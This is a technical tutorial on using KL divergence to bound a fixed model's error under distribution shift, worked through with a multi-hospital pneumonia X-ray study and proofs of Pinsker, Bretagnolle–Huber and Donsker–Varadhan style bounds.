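# Information-theoretic lower bounds on a model's error under distribution shift

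## A fixed model, two distributions and the divergence between them

Distribution shift is a mismatch between a machine-learning model's training data and the data people later use it on. Statisticians treat each dataset as draws from a probability distribution, which specifies how often each kind of example occurs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard information-theoretic measure of how far one distribution is from another, and a family of theorems relates it to the model's error on the new data. Some of these theorems give upper bounds on the error. Others give lower bounds, meaning that the error cannot fall below some amount, though "cannot" has three quite different meanings in this literature. Both kinds of bound matter to AI safety researchers because behaviour that is very rare on training inputs may become common on other inputs.

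For example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia at one site and tested them at the others. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The network trained on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 at NIH.

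Call the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. Both cover inputs and labels together, so a draw from P is an NIH image with its diagnosis. The model is a fixed predictor: its parameters no longer change, and its makers chose them without labelled data from Q. A loss function attaches a number to each example, for instance 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The training risk R_P is the expected loss under P, the deployment risk R_Q is the expected loss under Q, and both are population values, the averages over an endless supply of patients. (The AUC compares patients in pairs, so it is not itself a risk in this sense. The error rate is.)

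Two gaps separate the score on the training sample from the error in use:

R_Q = (average loss on the training sample) + (R_P − that average) + (R_Q − R_P)

The middle term is the ordinary finite-sample gap that classical learning theory studies, and it normally shrinks as the sample from P grows. The last term is the shift gap. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats it as a separate error term due to changing distributions, and more data from P does not guarantee that it is small. In the X-ray study, the network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had the most data and the best internal AUC, 0.931, but also the largest drop, to 0.815 in Indiana. Part of the 0.931 came from a shortcut. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

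Sampling noise also affects the measured shift gap, this time through the sample from Q. The NIH-trained network scored 0.725 in Indiana, an apparently small loss, but only 39 of the Indiana radiographs showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.644 to 0.807. That interval is consistent with no gap or with a gap larger than the one at Mount Sinai.

Drops like this are common in medicine. A 2025 systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found worse performance on external than internal data in all six of its studies, but by widely varying amounts. One classifier's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%, while another's specificity fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients, with its sensitivity unchanged. In a 2025 study of breast masses, *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, every model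 did worse on outside data, by 0.12 AUC on average. A shift can also lower a model's error, as it would at a hospital with easier patients, and any theorem about R_Q has to allow for that.

### Measuring the distance

The KL divergence of Q from P is

D(Q‖P) = the expectation, under Q, of log(dQ/dP)

where dQ/dP is the density ratio, how much more likely an example is in deployment than in training. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q agree.

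Take the diagnosis alone and ignore the image. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of NIH radiographs and 34.2% of Mount Sinai's. With NIH as P and Mount Sinai as Q,

D(Q‖P) = 0.342 × ln(0.342/0.012) + 0.658 × ln(0.658/0.988) ≈ 1.15 − 0.27 = 0.88 nats

This is the binary divergence d(0.342‖0.012), the KL divergence between two coins with those probabilities of heads. An observer of diagnoses from Mount Sinai gains, on average, 0.88 nats of evidence per patient that they do not come from NIH.

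The reverse divergence, D(P‖Q), is 0.36 nats. It is smaller because a patient without pneumonia is only weak evidence for NIH, where nearly all patients lack it, while a case of pneumonia is strong evidence for Mount Sinai, where it is common. If the NIH data contained no pneumonia, D(Q‖P) would be infinite, since a single case would rule out NIH. D(P‖Q) would be only 0.42 nats, because no number of patients without pneumonia could rule out Mount Sinai. Papers differ on which letter stands for the training distribution, so the order of the arguments is worth checking before using a formula.

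The divergence is easy to compute when a shift only narrows the population. If Q is P restricted to a set A, then D(Q‖P) = −ln P(A) (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*). Mount Sinai had 31,076 portable radiographs with a recorded department, and 2,235 of them came from the emergency department. If a model is trained on all those records and used only on the emergency ones, the divergence is ln(31,076/2,235), about 2.6 nats. The reverse divergence is infinite because the emergency records contain no ward patients.

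Divergences add across independent parts. The divergence is 0.88 nats for one diagnosis and 88 nats for a hundred independent diagnoses, so it matters whether a theorem uses the divergence per example or the divergence of a whole dataset. Divergences also add within a single example. If two image distributions differ by an imperceptible 0.01 nats in each of a thousand independent pixels, the divergence between them is 10 nats, but a model that ignores those pixels has the same error on both.

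### Inputs, labels and what survives processing

Since an example is an input x with a label y, its divergence splits in two. The chain rule is

D(Q‖P) = D(Q_X‖P_X) + E_Q[ D(Q_{Y|x}‖P_{Y|x}) ]

The first term compares the distributions of inputs, and the second compares the distributions of labels given an input, averaged over the inputs seen in deployment. Under covariate shift, only the first term is positive. The images change, but the probability of each diagnosis given an image stays the same. Under concept shift, the second term is positive. In practice, both terms are often positive.

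Suppose that pneumonia looked identical at the two hospitals, that healthy lungs did too, and that only the prevalence differed. Machine-learning researchers call this label shift, but it also changes the probability of pneumonia given an image, so it counts as concept shift in the terms of the chain rule. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia given any image would be about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH, so an image that warrants a 10% probability at NIH would warrant 83% at Mount Sinai. The AUC would stay the same, because it depends only on how the model scores sick patients and how it scores healthy ones, whatever their proportions. The fall from 0.750 to 0.695 must therefore have another cause, such as different scanners, different patients, or differences in labeling, since one text-reading program produced the NIH labels and another produced Mount Sinai's.

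*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) makes the same split with a different quantity, the mutual information between an example and a variable that records whether the example went into the training set or the test set. This mutual information compares each distribution with a mixture of the two, so it never exceeds ln 2, while D(Q‖P) is unbounded. The paper's measure of concept shift therefore differs from the second term above, and a value computed for one cannot be used in a theorem about the other.

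The other basic tool is the data-processing inequality. If we apply the same operation to draws from P and from Q, the divergence between the results is at most D(Q‖P). The proof applies the chain rule in two ways to the divergence between the joint distributions of input and output. Conditioning on the input shows that this joint divergence equals D(Q‖P), because the operation is the same on both sides. Conditioning on the output instead splits it into the divergence between the outputs plus an expected divergence between the inputs given the outputs. The second term is never negative, so the divergence between the outputs is at most D(Q‖P).

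The inequality can show that two distributions are far apart. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH radiographs and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Let the operation be to check whether the network labels an image as Mount Sinai. It does so for 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and at most 0.05% of NIH images, and the binary divergence between those rates is about 7.5 nats. Ignoring sampling error, the divergence between the two image distributions is therefore at least 7.5 nats, compared with 0.88 for the diagnoses. Yet the AUC for pneumonia fell by only 0.055. A network can identify a hospital from features such as the laterality labels on its films, and these add to the divergence whether or not they affect the error.

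The other use is to let the operation be the loss itself. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the inequality becomes

d(R_Q‖R_P) ≤ D(Q‖P)

which traps the deployment risk in an interval around the training risk. Everything about the images has dropped out except how often the model is wrong.

### Three meanings of "lower bound"

Suppose a model has a 20% error rate under P and the deployment distribution is known to be within 0.05 nats of P. In this setting, papers use "lower bound" for three different claims.

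- (a) Every nearby shift leaves at least some error. No Q within 0.05 nats brings this model's error below about 8.5%.
- (b) Some nearby shift causes at least some error. At least one Q within 0.05 nats raises it to about 33.5%.
- (c) Every model must err on one of two distributions or labellings. If two hospitals label the same images in opposite ways, any model is wrong at least half the time at one of them.

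The floor in (a) limits how much a favorable shift can reduce the error. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) derives such floors and matching ceilings for a particular model without looking inside it. The floor falls quickly, reaching 0 once the permitted divergence is −ln 0.8 (about 0.22 nats), because Q can then be P restricted to the examples that the model gets right. The bound is then vacuous, since every error rate is at least 0.

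Claim (b) comes from the study of worst cases. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) sets out the standard problem of finding the largest expected loss among all Q with D(Q‖P) at most ρ. If a hospital knows that its own Q is in that set, this maximum is an upper bound on its risk. The same number is also a lower bound on the harm that an adversary could do with a budget of ρ, and having two correct descriptions can confuse readers.

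The statement in (c) does not refer to a particular model. Federici and colleagues prove a version in which any model's training error and test error sum to at least a multiple of the concept shift. A small divergence is reassuring in (b), but it can also make it harder to identify the real target. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), two candidate targets differ by at most 7Δ/6 nats per draw, where Δ sets how far apart they are. If Δ is at most 3/(28n), then n draws from the target are too few to tell the candidates apart reliably, and for any learning algorithm there is a candidate on which its error is at least Δ/8 with probability at least 3/8.

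Most misreadings of the subject come from confusing these claims. At a divergence of 0.05 nats, there is a Q on which the model's error is 33.5%, but the hospital's actual Q may be a different one, and the error need not rise at all. It is therefore a mistake to report that the error must rise to 33.5%. It is also a mistake to treat (c), a statement about all models facing a pair of possibilities, as a forecast for one model facing one of them.

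### Conditions to watch

If Q puts any mass where P has none, D(Q‖P) is infinite and the inequality above permits every error rate from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the size of the density ratio matters. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) gives an example with P uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and Q uniform on its lower half. The divergence is ln 2, and the density ratio never exceeds 2, so no model's error rate can more than double if the labelling rule stays the same. This guarantee is lost if the model is trained on the lower half and deployed on the whole interval.

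The range of the loss matters just as much. An error rate cannot exceed 1, but a financial loss or a squared error may have no limit, so moving a little probability to where the loss is large can greatly raise the expected loss. *What's in a ball?* (2015) shows that the worst-case expected loss within a fixed KL divergence is infinite for some heavy-tailed starting distributions. Even when the tails are light, a small divergence can allow a substantial change in rare events. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) starts from an exponential distribution and moves 2/N of the probability mass far into the tail. When N is one million, this can raise the value exceeded with probability one in a million from 13.8 to at least 18.8, while the divergence stays below 0.00002 nats and the average barely changes.

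Using these bounds also requires knowing D(Q‖P), which a hospital would have to estimate, and estimating it from images is hard. The hospital detector shows that the divergence is at least 7.5 nats, but the floor in (a) requires an upper bound. Underestimating the divergence makes the floor too high and the worst-case error too low.

Finally, the model's makers must not have used labels from Q. Claims (a) and (b) still hold if they did, as long as the parameters then stay fixed and R_P is the risk of the final model. Claim (c) may fail, because it depends on the same model being used in both possible worlds, and a team with enough labelled deployment data can find out which world it is in and choose its model accordingly.

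## Proofs for bounded losses: how far one model's error can move

Data processing gave d(R_Q‖R_P) ≤ D(Q‖P) for a loss that is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The inequality also holds for any loss between 0 and 1, such as the squared error of a predicted probability. If a model gives a 30% probability of pneumonia to a patient who has it, its squared error is 0.7², or 0.49. A loss with any other finite range, from a to b, can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting a and dividing by b − a.

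### Turning a loss into a coin flip

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove the graded case by adding a random number to each example. They trace the result to Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz's *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016), a paper on bandit problems, in which a gambler learns by trial which of several slot machines pays best. The construction has three steps:

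1. Draw an example and compute the model's loss on it.
2. Draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the example.
3. Report heads if U is at most the loss, and tails otherwise.

An example with a loss of 0.49 gives heads 49% of the time. Averaged over examples from P, the chance of heads is therefore R_P, and averaged over examples from Q it is R_Q. The number U has the same distribution in both cases, so by the chain rule it adds nothing to the divergence between them. The three steps are also the same in both cases, so the divergence between the two coins is at most the divergence between the two distributions:

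d(R_Q‖R_P) ≤ D(Q‖P)

The proof assumes nothing about the model except that it is fixed and its loss is bounded. The model could be a linear regression or a very large neural network, and the shift could change the inputs, the labels or both.

For a loss of 0 or 1, the chain rule also shows how much the inequality gives away:

D(Q‖P) = d(R_Q‖R_P) + R_Q × D(Q_wrong‖P_wrong) + (1 − R_Q) × D(Q_right‖P_right)

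P_wrong and P_right are P restricted to the examples the model gets wrong and right, and Q_wrong and Q_right are defined the same way for Q. Only the first term measures a change in how often the model errs. The other two measure changes in which examples it gets wrong and which it gets right. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the model is exactly as accurate on the new images, the first term is zero, even if the images look very different.

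### The interval for a model with 10% error

Suppose R_P = 0.10 and D(Q‖P) = 0.05 nats. The binary divergence d(q‖0.10) is zero at q = 0.10 and rises on both sides. The equation

q ln(q/0.10) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.90) = 0.05

has two solutions, about 0.021 and 0.207, which a computer finds at once. The deployment error therefore lies between 2.1% and 20.7%.

No narrower interval is possible from these two numbers alone, because some Q reaches each end. Q reaches the upper end when it makes every mistake 2.07 times as common as under P and every correct answer 0.88 times as common. For the lower end, the factors are 0.21 and 1.09. Neither change alters the mix of examples within the mistakes or within the correct answers, so the last two terms of the decomposition are zero and the whole divergence comes from the change in error rate, which is rarely true of real shifts. The lower end is a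 bound in sense (a), and the upper end is a bound in sense (b).

A shift of a given size usually moves the risk less when the loss is graded than when it is 0 or 1. Suppose a model's loss is 0.05 on half of its training examples and 0.15 on the other half. Its training risk is again 0.10, but a shift of 0.05 nats can only move the risk to between 0.084 and 0.116, and no shift can move it outside 0.05 to 0.15 without introducing new kinds of example. If every loss were exactly 0.10, reweighting the examples would not change the risk. Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017) point out in *How biased is your model?* that among quantities with a given range and average, the one that takes only the two extreme values is the most spread out. The 0-or-1 loss is therefore the worst case, so the coin-flip interval also holds for graded losses with the same range and average, but it is often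 wider than necessary. They also prove that, for any bounded loss, exponentially tilted distributions reach the exact ends of the range of possible risks. These distributions matter more when the loss has no upper limit, the case treated next.

The upper end can also be used in reverse, to find the smallest shift that would raise the error to a given level. This is useful to a hospital that doesn't know what divergence to expect but knows what error rate it would find intolerable. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) defines a system's stability as the smallest KL divergence that pushes its performance past a chosen threshold. For a model with 10% error, the smallest shift that doubles the error has a divergence of d(0.20‖0.10), or 0.044 nats. Raising the error to 30% takes 0.154 nats, and raising it to 50% takes 0.511. The paper justifies this approach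 by arguing that a tolerable loss is easier to choose than a radius in nats. That seems right, though people still have to judge whether 0.044 nats is a large shift.

### Pinsker's inequality

Many papers replace the exact interval with a formula that is easier to use, Pinsker's inequality:

|R_Q − R_P| ≤ √(D(Q‖P)/2)

As a function of q, the binary divergence d(q‖p) has value zero and slope zero at q = p, and its second derivative, 1/(q(1 − q)), is at least 4. Therefore d(q‖p) is at least 2(q − p)². Combining this with the coin-flip inequality and solving for the gap gives the formula.

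At 0.05 nats, the formula allows the error to change by up to 0.158. For the model with 10% error, this gives a vacuous lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 0.258, compared with 0.021 and 0.207.

The loss of precision comes from the number 4. The product q(1 − q) is the variance of a coin flip, which is largest for a fair coin, so Pinsker's inequality treats every model as though it erred half the time. Gourgoulias and colleagues give a first-order approximation that uses the real variance: the largest change is about the standard deviation of the loss under P times √(2D). For the 10% model the standard deviation is 0.3, and the approximate interval is 0.005 to 0.195. This is more accurate than Pinsker's but it is not a guarantee, since the true upper end is 0.207. (Their formula for the Hoeffding bound, which should agree with Pinsker's, is twice as wide as it needs to be. Carrying out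 the minimisation they describe gives √(D/2) for a loss between 0 and 1.)

There are guaranteed refinements too. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses one that works well for small error rates. When the error falls, d(R_Q‖R_P) is at least (R_P − R_Q)²/(2R_P), so

R_Q ≥ R_P − √(2 R_P D(Q‖P))

For the 10% model, the refined floor reaches zero at 0.05 nats, compared with 0.02 for Pinsker's floor and 0.105 for the exact one. At an error of 1%, the gap between Pinsker's floor and the other two is proportionally larger: Pinsker's reaches zero at 0.0002 nats, the refined floor at 0.005 and the exact floor at 0.010.

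Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a short proof of another refinement, due to Ordentlich and Weinberger, which replaces the 2 in 2(q − p)² with ln((1 − p)/p)/(1 − 2p). For p = 0.10 this factor is 2.75, and the interval at 0.05 nats becomes 0 to 0.235. No larger factor would work for every q, because the inequality is exact when q = 1 − p, which is 0.90 here. But a shift of 0.05 nats keeps q far from 0.90, so the bound is not exact at that shift. Since solving the exact equation takes only a few lines of code, the formulas are mostly useful in proofs and for rough estimates.

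### When each end becomes vacuous

The lower end is zero whenever D(Q‖P) is at least −ln(1 − R_P), which is 0.105 nats for a model with 10% error and 0.010 nats for one with 1%. At the threshold, Q can be P restricted to the examples the model gets right, which have probability 1 − R_P.

The upper end reaches 1 when D(Q‖P) = −ln R_P, with Q equal to P restricted to the model's mistakes. At 10% error, this divergence is 2.3 nats. The two thresholds are very different unless the model is close to guessing.

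| Training error R_P | Interval for R_Q at 0.05 nats | Lower end is 0 from | Upper end is 1 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 to 5.5% | 0.010 nats | 4.61 nats |
| 10% | 2.1% to 20.7% | 0.105 nats | 2.30 nats |
| 20% | 8.5% to 33.5% | 0.223 nats | 1.61 nats |
| 50% | 34.3% to 65.7% | 0.693 nats | 0.693 nats |

For small error rates, −ln(1 − R_P) is approximately R_P. A shift of about 0.01 nats can therefore remove all the errors of a model that errs once in a hundred examples, and about 0.001 nats is enough if the model errs once in a thousand. For comparison, if the prevalence of pneumonia at NIH rose from 1.2% to 3%, the change in diagnoses alone would contribute about 0.010 nats, and most shifts worth studying are at least that large.

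Bounds in sense (a) are therefore informative mainly for poor models. If a classifier is right half the time, no shift of 0.05 nats can bring its error below 34%, which limits how much better it could look on an easier population. If a classifier is right 99% of the time, the same bound guarantees only that its error is at least 0, because a good model's mistakes are a small part of P and removing a small part of a distribution is a small change. D(Q‖P) alone therefore cannot prove that a good model must make errors in deployment.

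The upper end remains informative at much larger divergences. For a model with 1% error, it stays below 1 until the divergence reaches 4.61 nats. It also grows faster in relative terms when the original error is smaller. At 0.05 nats, the error can rise by a factor of 5.5 for the 1% model, 2.07 for the 10% model and 1.31 for the 50% model, which is why the upper end is useful for rare failures in deployed systems.

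The portable radiographs from Mount Sinai show that the upper end of the KL bound can be much higher than necessary. Emergency records made up 7.2% of them, so moving from all the records to the emergency records alone is a shift of about 2.6 nats. If a model erred on 10% of all the records, its errors could include every emergency record, and the bound correctly allows an error of 100%. If it erred on 1%, the KL bound allows an emergency error of up to 70%, but simple counting limits it to 13.9% (1% divided by 7.2%), even if every mistake was on an emergency record. The KL bound is weaker because it has to hold for every Q at that divergence, including ones that make a few examples a hundred times as common, while this shift makes every emergency record more common by the same factor of 13.9.

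### Reversing the direction

The coin-flip proof works equally well with P first:

d(R_P‖R_Q) ≤ D(P‖Q)

The unknown R_Q is now in the second argument. For R_P = 0.10 and D(P‖Q) = 0.05 nats, the inequality reads

0.10 ln(0.10/R_Q) + 0.90 ln(0.90/(1 − R_Q)) ≤ 0.05

and R_Q lies between 0.031 and 0.220. The interval is a little higher at both ends than the one for D(Q‖P). The more important difference is in how it widens. As R_Q approaches zero, the first term grows without limit, so no finite D(P‖Q) permits an error of zero. A deployment distribution with none of the model's mistakes would lack examples that P contains, which makes D(P‖Q) infinite. The second term keeps R_Q below 1 in the same way. At 2.3 nats, where the upper end for D(Q‖P) reaches 1, the upper end for D(P‖Q) is about 0.946.

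A floor that never reaches zero sounds stronger than it is. Leaving out the part of the second term that depends on R_Q gives

R_Q ≥ exp(−(D(P‖Q) + h)/R_P)

where h is the entropy of a coin with probability R_P, −R_P ln R_P − (1 − R_P) ln(1 − R_P). The division by R_P does the damage. With a 10% error rate, every additional 0.1 nats divides the floor by about e once the floor is small. The exact floor is 1.6% at 0.105 nats and about two in a million at 1 nat. With a 1% error rate it is already down to 0.0025% at 0.05 nats. Gerchinovitz and colleagues use a simpler version with ln 2 in place of h, which is always true because h never exceeds ln 2. But for the 10% model at 0.05 nats it gives a floor of 0.06%, far below the exact 3.1%. Reversing the divergence thus replaces a vacuous floor with one that is positive but, for a good model, usually negligible.

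Confusing D(Q‖P) with D(P‖Q) leads to false claims. If D(Q‖P) is 0.105 nats, entering that number in the formula for D(P‖Q) gives a floor of 1.6%. The true floor is zero, since Q may be P restricted to the examples the model gets right. Gerchinovitz and colleagues write the divergence with P first, so a reader who applies their floor to D(Q‖P) has to swap P and Q, which also swaps the roles of the two risks.

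The kind of shift determines which direction of the divergence gives the better bound. Selecting a narrower population leaves D(Q‖P) finite and makes D(P‖Q) infinite. Adding new kinds of example does the opposite. Suppose that 5% of deployment images come from a scanner whose output never occurs in training, and that the other 95% follow P. Then D(Q‖P) is infinite, and the bound based on it allows any error from 0 to 1. D(P‖Q) is −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats, which limits the error of the model with 10% error under P to at most 22.2%. The actual worst case is 14.5%, which occurs when the model is wrong on every image from the new scanner.

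The direction of the divergence matters most for a model that makes no errors under P. If D(Q‖P) is finite, the model makes none under Q either, because any event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. If only D(P‖Q) is known, the error under Q can be as high as 1 − exp(−D(P‖Q)), which is 5% for the new scanner. When both divergences are finite and known, both inequalities apply. If each is at most 0.05 nats, a model with 10% error under P has between 3.1% and 20.7% error under Q.

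### When the training risk is itself an estimate

All of these intervals start from R_P, which developers estimate from a test sample, but developers cannot substitute the sample for P itself. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, which measures shifts with the Hellinger distance instead of the KL divergence, notes that any continuous distribution is at the maximum distance from a finite sample. The KL divergence from the sample to such a distribution is infinite. Developers can instead bound R_P and then apply the shift inequality.

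The first step uses the binary divergence again. If the true error rate is R_P, the probability that the error rate on n test examples is at least as far from R_P as r is, on the same side, is at most exp(−n d(r‖R_P)). Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 test examples. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each side, R_P must satisfy d(0.10‖R_P) ≤ 0.0037, which puts it between 7.6% and 12.8%. With a shift of D(Q‖P) = 0.05 nats, the lowest possible R_Q comes from the lower value of R_P and the highest from the upper, so the interval for R_Q is 0.9% to 24.4%. Without sampling error, the interval was 2.1% to 20.7%.

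*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) inverts the binary divergence in the same argument, but starts from a weighted average of the training losses. It weights each loss by a density ratio, so that the average estimates the risk on the new inputs, and then rescales the average to lie between 0 and 1. This requires knowing more about the shift than its size in nats, but it can give an upper bound for the shift that actually occurred, while the interval above has to cover every shift of the same size.

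### The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality

Pinsker's inequality permits any change in a bounded loss once the divergence reaches 2 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality never quite does. It concerns the total variation distance V, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, and the expected value of a loss between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than V. The inequality is

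V ≤ √(1 − exp(−D(Q‖P)))

and it also holds with D(P‖Q), because V is the same in both directions.

The proof sums the smaller of P and Q over all points, which gives 1 − V, and then the larger, which gives 1 + V. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these sums is at least the square of the sum of √(P × Q). Jensen's inequality shows that this square is at least exp(−D). Therefore 1 − V² ≥ exp(−D), which rearranges to the result.

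*On f-Divergences* (2018) calculates that Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound on V for divergences up to 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber the tighter one above that. Bretagnolle–Huber is loose at small divergences. If Q is P restricted to an event of probability e, the divergence is −ln e and Bretagnolle–Huber gives V ≤ √(1 − e), which also appears in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026). For the 10% model restricted to its correct answers, e is 0.9 and the true distance is 0.1, while Bretagnolle–Huber gives a bound of 0.316 and Pinsker gives 0.230.

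For one model with a known training risk, Bretagnolle–Huber adds nothing to the exact interval, because it does not use R_P. For a model with 1% training error and a shift of 3 nats, the exact upper end is 77%, while Bretagnolle–Huber gives 98.5% and Pinsker's inequality gives a number above 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber formula works at any divergence and requires neither error rate, which makes it useful for questions about distinguishing two distributions from many examples. Divergences add across independent examples, so the total quickly exceeds 2 nats.

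Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, puts the inequality in that form. Suppose someone sees n independent examples, all from P or all from Q, and has to decide which. The two possible errors are choosing Q when the truth is P and choosing P when the truth is Q. Whatever rule they use, the larger of the two error probabilities is at least

¼ exp(−n D(P‖Q))

Her proof follows the same steps but replaces 1 + V with 2, which loses some precision but simplifies the formula. The formula gives a bound in sense (c) for the diagnoses at NIH and Mount Sinai, where the reverse divergence is 0.36 nats per patient. Telling the hospitals apart with both error probabilities at most 1% takes at least nine diagnoses.

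Gerchinovitz and colleagues sharpen the constant and show where the inequality is most useful, namely when the divergence is large and an event is nearly certain under P. An alarm for distribution shift has this form. Suppose a hospital checks batches of 40 images, wants at most 1% false alarms, and faces a shift with D(P‖Q) = 0.05 nats per image. A batch then carries 2 nats. Their version gives

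probability of silence under Q ≥ 0.99 − 1 + 0.69 × exp(−2) ≈ 0.084

No matter how the alarm works, it misses at least 8.4% of the shifted batches. The exact binary inequality raises this lower bound to 12.5%, while Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of zero.

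## Proofs for unbounded losses: what the tails must satisfy

The interval for a bounded loss requires rescaling the loss to between 0 and 1, which is impossible if the loss has no maximum. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how many days each patient will stay, and the loss is the absolute error in days. The average error under P could be one day even if the model sometimes predicts a week for a patient who stays a year, and a shift could make such errors common. Any upper bound on R_Q therefore needs information about the tail of the loss, meaning how quickly large losses become rare.

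### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

The moment generating function of the loss contains this information:

M(c) = E_P[exp(c × (loss − R_P))]

Small losses dominate the average when c is negative, and large losses dominate it when c is positive. For positive c, M(c) is therefore infinite unless large losses are rare enough.

A formula due to Donsker and Varadhan connects such averages to the KL divergence. Let g be any function of an example for which E_P[exp(g)] is finite, and let P_g be P reweighted in proportion to exp(g), so that dP_g/dP = exp(g)/E_P[exp(g)]. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged under Q, is E_Q[g] − log E_P[exp(g)]. It is also D(Q‖P) − D(Q‖P_g), because log(dP_g/dP) equals log(dQ/dP) − log(dQ/dP_g). Setting the two expressions equal gives

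E_Q[g] = log E_P[exp(g)] + D(Q‖P) − D(Q‖P_g)

The last divergence is never negative, so

E_Q[g] ≤ log E_P[exp(g)] + D(Q‖P)

with equality only when Q is P_g.

Gourgoulias and colleagues take g to be c × (loss − R_P), with c positive, and divide by c. Every such c gives a valid upper bound on R_Q − R_P, and the smallest is the best. Repeating the argument with −c bounds the change in the other direction. Their first theorem combines the two, with D short for D(Q‖P):

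R_P − min [log M(−c) + D]/c ≤ R_Q ≤ R_P + min [log M(c) + D]/c

Both minima are over positive c. The theorem requires M(c) to be finite for all c in some interval around zero, so the probability of a loss above L must fall at least exponentially as L grows.

Suppose the length-of-stay model's error exceeds L days with probability exp(−L), which gives an average error of one day. Then log M(c) is −c − ln(1 − c) for c below 1, and the ends of the interval are the two solutions of

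m − 1 − ln m = D

At 0.05 nats they are 0.72 and 1.35 days.

### Which shifts reach the ends

The second theorem of Gourgoulias and colleagues shows that this interval is usually as narrow as possible. Let P_c be the exponentially tilted distribution that reweights P in proportion to exp(c × loss). P_c reaches the upper end of the interval for some positive c and the lower end for some negative c.

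The proof for the upper end minimises [log M(c) + D]/c. Write Λ(c) for log M(c). Setting the derivative to zero gives

cΛ′(c) − Λ(c) = D

The left side is zero at c = 0 and rises with c, because its derivative is c times the variance of the loss under P_c. The left side also equals D(P_c‖P), so the best c is the one that puts P_c at divergence D from P. At that c, the bound equals Λ′(c), which is the actual difference between the risk under P_c and R_P.

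In the length-of-stay example, the worst shift of 0.05 nats has c ≈ 0.26. It makes patients with no error 0.74 times as common, patients with a five-day error 2.7 times as common and patients with a ten-day error about ten times as common. There is no reason to expect real changes in a hospital's patients to follow this pattern. Gourgoulias and colleagues note that the interval can be too pessimistic when only a restricted family of shifts is possible. Here, though, knowing that the errors will still follow an exponential distribution doesn't narrow the interval, because tilting one exponential distribution gives another.

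If some distribution Q attains the upper bound, the bound is also a lower bound in sense (b), because some shift of D nats then causes at least that much loss. Without such a Q, the worst-case loss may be smaller than the bound, as it usually is with Pinsker's inequality.

Tilting fails to attain the upper end in two cases. The first, which also occurs with error rates, is when Q contains only examples with the maximum loss, so further divergence cannot raise the risk. Gourgoulias and colleagues treated this as the only exception in their 2017 preprint, but added one for unbounded losses in the 2020 journal version. Suppose the density of the loss at x is proportional to exp(−x)/(1 + x)⁴. Tilting works only up to c = 1, where the divergence is 0.146 nats and the risk has risen from 0.27 to 0.50. Beyond that point, the upper end rises by 1 for every additional nat, and no Q reaches it, though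 some come arbitrarily close. *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) describes the same "pathological" case for investment portfolios. Whether any Q reaches the upper end hardly matters for sense (b), because for any loss below it, there is still a shift that causes that loss.

The same mathematics gives the smallest shift that raises the risk to a chosen level y. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* calculates it as the largest value, over c, of c × y − log E_P[exp(c × loss)]. Doubling the average error in the length-of-stay example takes a divergence of 2 − 1 − ln 2, or 0.307 nats. Probability theorists call this a large-deviations rate, because the chance that n independent losses from P average at least y shrinks roughly like exp(−n × rate). A shift of small divergence can therefore raise the risk to levels that the average loss in a sample from P could plausibly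 reach by chance.

### Formulas for light tails

Developers rarely know M(c) exactly, but any upper bound on it gives a valid, wider interval. A loss is sub-Gaussian if log M(c) is at most c²σ²/2 for every c and some number σ, as it would be for a normal distribution with variance σ². The upper bound on the change in risk is then

cσ²/2 + D/c

which is smallest at c = √(2D)/σ. The same calculation works for −c, so

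|R_Q − R_P| ≤ √(2σ²D)

For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma lets us take σ² = 1/4, and the formula becomes Pinsker's inequality. For a loss with a normal distribution, the bound is exact, because tilting moves the average by σ√(2D) and leaves the variance unchanged.

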